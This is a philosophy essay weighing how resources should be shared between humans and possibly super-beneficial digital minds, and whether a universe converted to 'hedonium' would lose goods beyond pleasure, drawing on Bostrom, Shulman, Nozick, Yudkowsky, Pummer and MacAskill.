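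In 2023 Bostrom and Shulman suggested several minimum shares for humans. They think the case is strongest for giving everybody a fantastically good life, weaker for giving each person a quadrillionth of the accessible universe, and weakest for giving humanity a significant fraction of it, such as 10 percent. For eight billion people, a quadrillionth each comes to 0.0008 percent, less than C offers. Ten percent is a thousand times what C offers, and a total utilitarian would have to give up about a tenth of everything to provide it.

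C might be a good compromise without being the best outcome. If we replace one happy human with ten super-beneficiaries who are each a hundred times better off, total and average well-being both rise. The outcome is also better according to the usual theories that give extra weight to the worst off. We can repeat this replacement until no humans are left.

Group prioritarianism is meant to prevent this by giving extra weight to worse-off groups. It applies a curve to each group's total well-being, so that gains count for less the better off the group already is, and then adds the results. Suppose the curve is a square root and super-beneficiaries get 1,000 times as much well-being as humans from the same resources. If humans receive *x* percent of the resources and super-beneficiaries *y* percent, the total value is √*x* + √(1000*y*). The total is greatest when *y* = 1000*x*, so humans should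 get about 0.1 percent. If super-beneficiaries instead get 10,000 times as much well-being, humans should get about 0.01 percent, as in policy C.

If the curve is logarithmic, however, humans would get half. Their share also depends on what counts as a group. If every individual is a separate group, or everyone belongs to the same one, the theory no longer protects humans. It can also favor adding one tolerable life to a small royal family over doubling the well-being of an enormous, poor population. Under group prioritarianism, someone who values only well-being can consistently keep humans around, but the theory gives little independent support to any particular share.

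### Keeping the bargain

Humans might agree to C, which leaves them 0.01 percent of resources, before creating the digital minds, but the digital minds might not honor it. They would outnumber us, and a utilitarian among them would see that taking our last 0.01 percent would do more good. They could also live through history much faster. At a thousand times our speed, they would go through 80,000 years of politics in 80 of our years. Bostrom and Shulman note that if wars and expropriations came as often in that time as they have in human history, we would have to survive an implausible number of them.

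Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement and will design their successors to do the same. They compare this with how we protect minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. Their later paper adds "treaty bots", AIs built to enforce an agreement. Each side would need to be sure that the other had not hidden a flaw in the bot, which would be difficult if one side was much cleverer.

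Designing minds to accept the bargain may itself be wrong. Many people would object if parents engineered an embryo to have particular wishes. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between that case and designing a digital mind. Parents can leave a child's inclinations to nature, but programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences. An engineered child might also have deeper desires that conflict with the engineered ones, a conflict that careful programmers might be able to avoid in a digital mind.

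The mind's approval is poor evidence that the arrangement is fair, even if its designers do nothing wrong, because they could have made it approve of slavery. In 2023, Bostrom and Shulman accepted that informed consent is an unreliable safeguard when someone has engineered it. They also warned that one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. Policy C is less worrying in this respect because the digital minds would receive nearly everything.

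### Whether they will exist

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, and 7 professional forecasters. They asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to estimate what share of all digital welfare, ten years after its creation, would come from minds with over 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for welfare. The median answer was 7.5 percent and the mean was 23.1 percent, but the most common answer was zero.

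Some respondents thought ten years was too short, or saw no commercial reason to build such minds. Others doubted that welfare capacity would keep pace with computing power, or that "1,000 times" a human's capacity meant anything. If welfare capacity does lag behind computing power, that counts against giant minds but in favor of many small ones. Respondents did expect many digital minds, and their median estimate was that these would together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one. The basic-income problem could therefore arise without the giant minds that Caviola and Saad asked about.

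Caviola and Saad add that the skeptics said little about the published arguments for super-beneficiaries and may not have known about them. The sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously, since most respondents had some connection to effective altruism, LessWrong or AI safety.

Some respondents think utilitarians might create super-beneficiaries on purpose. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. Torres (2026), in *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, fears that such utilitarians will persuade policymakers to grant AI models moral standing, which would be used as an excuse to neglect human needs.

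Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, revives Agar's argument to support restricting machine minds. Agar had argued against Hughes, among others, in 2010, and Hughes still rejects the argument as applied to enhanced humans, because he thinks they would change gradually and remain part of families and democracies. He thinks machine minds could be truly alien, and he proposes a "conservative immigration policy" under which they would gain legal status only as they earned our trust.

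Even a perfectly friendly super-beneficiary could have a stronger claim to our resources than we do, so the issue that Shulman and Bostrom raise is not quite one of trustworthiness. Hughes also says that we should admit beings prepared to live with us "in rough equality", which might exclude super-beneficiaries however friendly they were. But refusing them citizenship would not settle what we owed them if they already existed. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that almost any rights for AI would lead toward the disempowerment of humans, and they recommend building systems with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. If that worked, there would be no super-beneficiaries to make claims on us, but we would also lose whatever good their lives might have contained.

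## The objection that hedonium destroys other values

The super-beneficiaries that Shulman and Bostrom describe could have friends, projects and memories. Hedonium might have none of these, and many people think a universe of it would be a terrible waste however much pleasure it contained. We can state their objection as an argument:

1. A universe of hedonium would contain no knowledge, friendship, achievement or variety, and no lasting persons.
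2. Some of these things are good in themselves.
3. So turning the universe into hedonium would lose something good, even if it produced the most pleasure possible.

This objection is separate from the objection that humans would die. Someone could believe that pleasure is the only good and still think it wrong to kill people to make more of it. The objection to losing other values also applies even if nobody dies, for instance if the AI converts only uninhabited galaxies. The Milky Way reserve would therefore save humanity without answering this objection, because the other goods would still be missing everywhere else.

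The first premise is a prediction about what would take the fewest resources to build. A contributor to the EA Forum argues that pleasure and happy lives go together today only because people and animals are the only things that feel pleasure. The contributor thinks Bostrom once conflated the two in "Astronomical Waste" by treating the most well-being as if it meant the most worthwhile lives. An engineer could instead simulate the moment when a man hears his girlfriend accept his proposal and run it in a loop, which would take much less computation than simulating the whole relationship each time.

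Simulating people who know one another may also require more computation. If a hundred simulated people all know one another, each needs a mental model of 99 others, which makes 9,900 models in total. A hundred people living alone on separate islands need to represent only trees and rocks. Even if solitude made each of them a little less happy, the same computing power could support so many more of them that the total pleasure was greater.

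Perhaps pleasure requires consciousness, and consciousness requires something like a life. Armstrong's varied, happy agents would have much of what hedonium lacks according to the first premise. But the contributor replies that our values shouldn't depend on whether pleasure has these requirements. Suppose the most efficient pleasure were a butterfly's sip of nectar, repeated forever, and we would not want to fill the universe with it. Then we already care about something besides pleasure, even if such butterflies are impossible. Similarly, someone who would stop pursuing economic growth if it no longer made people better off doesn't ultimately care about growth. This reasoning is sound, but it won't persuade a hedonist who would accept a universe full of these butterflies.

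### The experience machine

The best-known argument for the second premise comes from the same book as the utility monster. Nozick imagines a machine that can give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great poem or being loved, while you float in a tank. You would not remember plugging in. If pleasure were all that mattered, you would have no reason to refuse a life in the machine that was more pleasant than your own. Nozick thinks we do have reasons to refuse, because we want to do things and not only feel as if we were doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality that nobody designed for us.

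*Lopsided Lives* (Pummer 2017) uses a cleaner version by the philosopher Roger Crisp. One person has a life full of friendship, knowledge and pleasure. Another has exactly the same experiences, but a computer produces them all. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good for the people who live them, but most of us think the first is better.

The experience machine is an imperfect comparison for hedonium. A person in the machine still has the experience of a past, plans and friends, which hedonium might lack, so someone could gladly enter the machine and still be appalled by hedonium. But some of our reluctance to enter the machine may come from having to leave real friends, and hedonium in an empty galaxy takes nothing from anyone.

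Some of the reluctance to enter Nozick's experience machine may also be a preference for whatever we are used to. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 54 percent wanted to leave, compared with 13 percent of those told they were really in a maximum-security prison and half of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. These answers suggest that contact with reality matters less than Nozick supposed, though it may still matter.

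In 2021, Kelly Inglis asked people about something much closer to hedonium, a machine that gives everyone pure pleasure with no simulated world. Only 5.3 percent of respondents thought this would be a good future. Inglis took the result as evidence against hedonism. It is at least evidence that very few people want hedonium, but a hedonist can reply that most people are wrong about what is good.

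### Discoveries that nobody made

Yudkowsky begins *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007) with a conversation he had with the futurist Greg Stock, who had predicted that pills would one day reproduce the joy of scientific discovery and be much more fun than doing science. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would make sure never to take them.

He accepts that we tend to do what makes us happy. But a result of an action need not be the only reason for it. If he takes an ibuprofen while writing, he may value the relief from his headache both for its own sake and because it lets him write. To show that happiness is the only thing we value, a hedonist would have to show that nothing else ever counts as a reason, even a small one.

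Yudkowsky thinks discoveries and works of art have value only if someone is there to enjoy them. A screensaver that makes beautiful pictures in a locked room is worth nothing to him. He thinks full value requires both a real discovery and a person who takes joy in it, and hedonium would provide only the joy.

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argues that leaving out one such element could ruin the whole future. A mind with nearly all our values except our dislike of repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another might feel that it was constantly making discoveries and helping friends, without doing either. He also considers a mind that makes real discoveries but isn't conscious and so cannot enjoy them. *In Praise of Boredom* puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of his list of qualities without which the future would lose most of its expected value.

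Yudkowsky thinks an intelligent mind would not necessarily get bored with hedonium. A mind with a fixed goal has reason to explore only until further searching is unlikely to be worthwhile, and should then keep using the best option it has found. The human desire for novelty for its own sake is a quirk of human evolution, so hedonium will be varied only if its makers want variety.

These examples make a good case that several things matter, but a much weaker case that a future without one of them would be worth nothing. *Value is Fragile* mostly refers readers to Yudkowsky's earlier posts for the defense of that claim. The replayed experience seems dull to us because we imagine watching all the repetitions, but the mind having it would not be bored if each repetition seemed new. Someone who thinks the first repetition was wonderful needs a reason to give the second no value.

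### What hedonists can reply

Many hedonists accept that the experience machine would be best for us and blame our reluctance to plug in on fear of technology, attachment to the familiar, or confusion between what is good for us and what is right. Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, finds these explanations inadequate, because many of us can set these influences aside and still not want to plug in. He suggests instead that the machine might give us less pleasure than real life. The deepest pleasures of love may require somebody who really loves us, since even excellent actors would get small things wrong over the years, and we would feel less happy without knowing why.

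If a machine could supply those pleasures too, Bramble thinks plugging in would be best. He admits that this may not seem right, but gives our intuition little weight because nobody has a clear idea of how such a machine would work. He doesn't discuss hedonium, but a hedonist could similarly argue that our judgments about it may deserve very little weight, because we have never felt anything like the bliss that engineers might design.

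There is some evidence that our ordinary scale is too short. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) quotes Bertrand Russell, who said he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky said that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect both men of exaggerating, but they think other kinds of minds might be capable of far better experiences. Dostoevsky's case is more relevant to hedonium, because his bliss came from a brain disorder rather than from achievement or friendship.

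This reply could show that pleasure is worth much more than we think, but it doesn't show that friendship is worth nothing. A pluralist can admit to knowing little about extreme bliss and still regret the loss of everything else.

Bramble's hedonism might also count against uniform hedonium. He holds that repeating exactly the same pleasure adds nothing in itself to how well a person's life goes, though it may be useful as refreshment. On this view, a mind that replayed one perfect second for a billion years would be no better off than after the first second. An engineer could try to avoid this problem by making a billion minds that each have the experience once. But Bramble is tempted to say that two people with exactly the same experiences from birth to death would really be one person, in which case the extra copies might add nothing either. Someone who accepted both ideas would have a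 purely hedonistic reason to want variety. Most hedonists, however, simply add up the pleasure, so they would still favor making more copies.

### Why several goods may not be enough

Bostrom's later account of a good future includes more than pleasure. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he asks what could make life worth living once technology had removed the need to work or strive. He starts with pleasure and adds the texture of experience (for example, enjoying something beautiful instead of feeling bare pleasure), activities done for their own sake, artificial purposes such as the goals of a game, and involvement with other people and their traditions. Pleasure is the only one of these that hedonium would be sure to supply.

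Valuing several goods doesn't determine how to divide a universe's resources among them. Suppose we have 1,000 units of resources. Each produces 1,000 units of value if we use it for hedonium, or one unit if we use it for other goods, such as knowledge and friendship. If these values simply add up, moving a unit of resources from hedonium to other goods gains one unit of value and loses 1,000. A pluralist who accepts these figures should convert everything to hedonium, as a hedonist would, though with some regret about losing the other goods.

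The table gives the best division under several rules. Totals are comparable only within a row.

| How the goods combine | Best division (hedonium / everything else) | Value of the best division | Value of all hedonium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add them up | 1,000 / 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Add the square roots of both | 999 / 1 | 1,000.5 | 1,000 |
| Add the square root of pleasure to the other goods | 250 / 750 | 1,250 | 1,000 |
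| Add them up, but ignore pleasure above 100,000 units | 100 / 900 | 100,900 | 100,000 |
| Multiply them and take the square root | 500 / 500 | About 15,800 | 0 |
| Count only whichever good is scarcer | 1 / 999 | 999 | 0 |

Diminishing returns that apply equally to everything change little, as in the square-root example of group prioritarianism, and hedonium still gets 99.9 percent of the resources. Capping pleasure moves most of the resources to other things, but a universe of only hedonium would still achieve 99 percent of the best possible total. But if five goods each had the same cap, and it was low enough for us to reach in all five, that universe would achieve only a fifth of the possible value.

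A universe containing only hedonium is worthless only under the last two rules, which require the goods to occur together. Even these rules require less than Yudkowsky wants. Blissful hedonium in one galaxy and joyless scientists in another would satisfy them, whereas he wants the person who makes the discovery to enjoy it.

### Pummer's challenge

Pummer raises a difficulty for anyone who uses caps or requires goods to occur together. He considers painful lives that contain no pleasure but as much knowledge and friendship as you like. It is hard to believe that adding more knowledge could improve such a life without limit. If a pluralist applies the limit only to lives with at least a certain amount of pain, then a slight increase in pain could turn a life whose value can grow without limit into one whose value is limited.

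The pluralist could instead cap what these goods contribute to any life. In Pummer's example, the cap is 1,000. Raising a life's other goods from 5 units to 200 adds 699 to its value, while raising them from 500 units to 20 million adds less than 0.01. He finds it implausible that the much larger increase should add so much less value. Hedonists don't face this problem, because they give the other goods no value of their own.

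Hedonium has the opposite imbalance, with an enormous amount of pleasure and nothing else, but someone who wants to limit its value faces a similar choice. If a universe's value is found by multiplying its goods, a universe with no friendship is worth nothing, but one with even a trace of friendship can have any value, however high, given enough pleasure. Counting only the scarcer good avoids this jump in value, but then almost all the pleasure may make no difference. Pummer leaves open whether arguments of this kind also support rivals of hedonism, but he suspects that they would be weaker, partly because people agree much more about pleasure and pain than about other goods.

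A cap seems easier to accept. It isn't obviously absurd that the billionth galaxy of identical pleasure matters less than the first. Also, Pummer's argument is about what is good for one individual, and a pluralist could cap the value of pleasure across a civilization without capping it within each life.

### Caps in a very large universe

Such a cap may not work if it applies to all the pleasure in existence. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the universe is probably far larger than the part we can reach, and may contain vast numbers of other civilizations. Our contribution would then change the total amount of pleasure only slightly, and over such a small change almost any smooth curve relating pleasure to value is nearly straight. Value would be nearly linear in our resources, and the best use of all of them could again be to make hedonium.

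Capping only the value that our own civilization adds is odd, because more bliss would then matter less if we had already made a lot of it, but not if strangers in another galaxy had. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that such a view can favor one option even when another is at least as likely to reach any given level of total value.

If value is linear, rejecting hedonism wouldn't preserve much variety either. Each region contributes to the total independently, so some arrangement of matter produces the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. That arrangement is hedonium for a hedonist, but for a pluralist it might be a small town of clever, affectionate people, copied across the 20 billion galaxies that MacAskill and Moorhouse think we could affect. A pluralist who objects to the copying has to value variety across the whole universe, which means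 the regions no longer contribute independently.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use "happiness machines", beings in bliss without meaningful autonomy or growth, to show how easily a future could miss most of its potential. A universe of these machines might lose almost everything of value if knowledge and friendship are essential, but if only experience matters, a universe of rich human lives could instead be an enormous waste.

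MacAskill and Moorhouse measure such losses with gambles. A future has half the value of the best one if it is exactly as good as an even chance of the best future and extinction otherwise. So a hedonist who values a flourishing human civilization at a billionth of a universe of hedonium should think that a two-in-a-billion chance of hedonium, with extinction otherwise, is better than the certainty of that civilization. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that someone can think a gamble is better and still believe it would be wrong to take it. The example still shows how much a hedonist must be willing to give up for hedonium when value is linear.

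Pluralists who judge a future by multiplying its scores on different goods have a similar problem. In one of the essays' examples, a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors. The average is 0.78, but the product is 0.02. Hedonium would do badly by this standard, but so would a happy and free society with one serious flaw that nobody had noticed. If five factors are each drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, their product averages about 0.03. Anyone who rejects hedonium because it lacks one essential good should therefore expect most other futures to fall far short too.

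A future can fall far short of the best possible one and still have value. A comment in *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against imagining a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value as barren or hollow. Our own world, even without its suffering, might be worth no more than that. The same caution applies when hedonists compare human civilization with hedonium, and when pluralists who accept that pleasure is good in itself call a universe of hedonium worthless.
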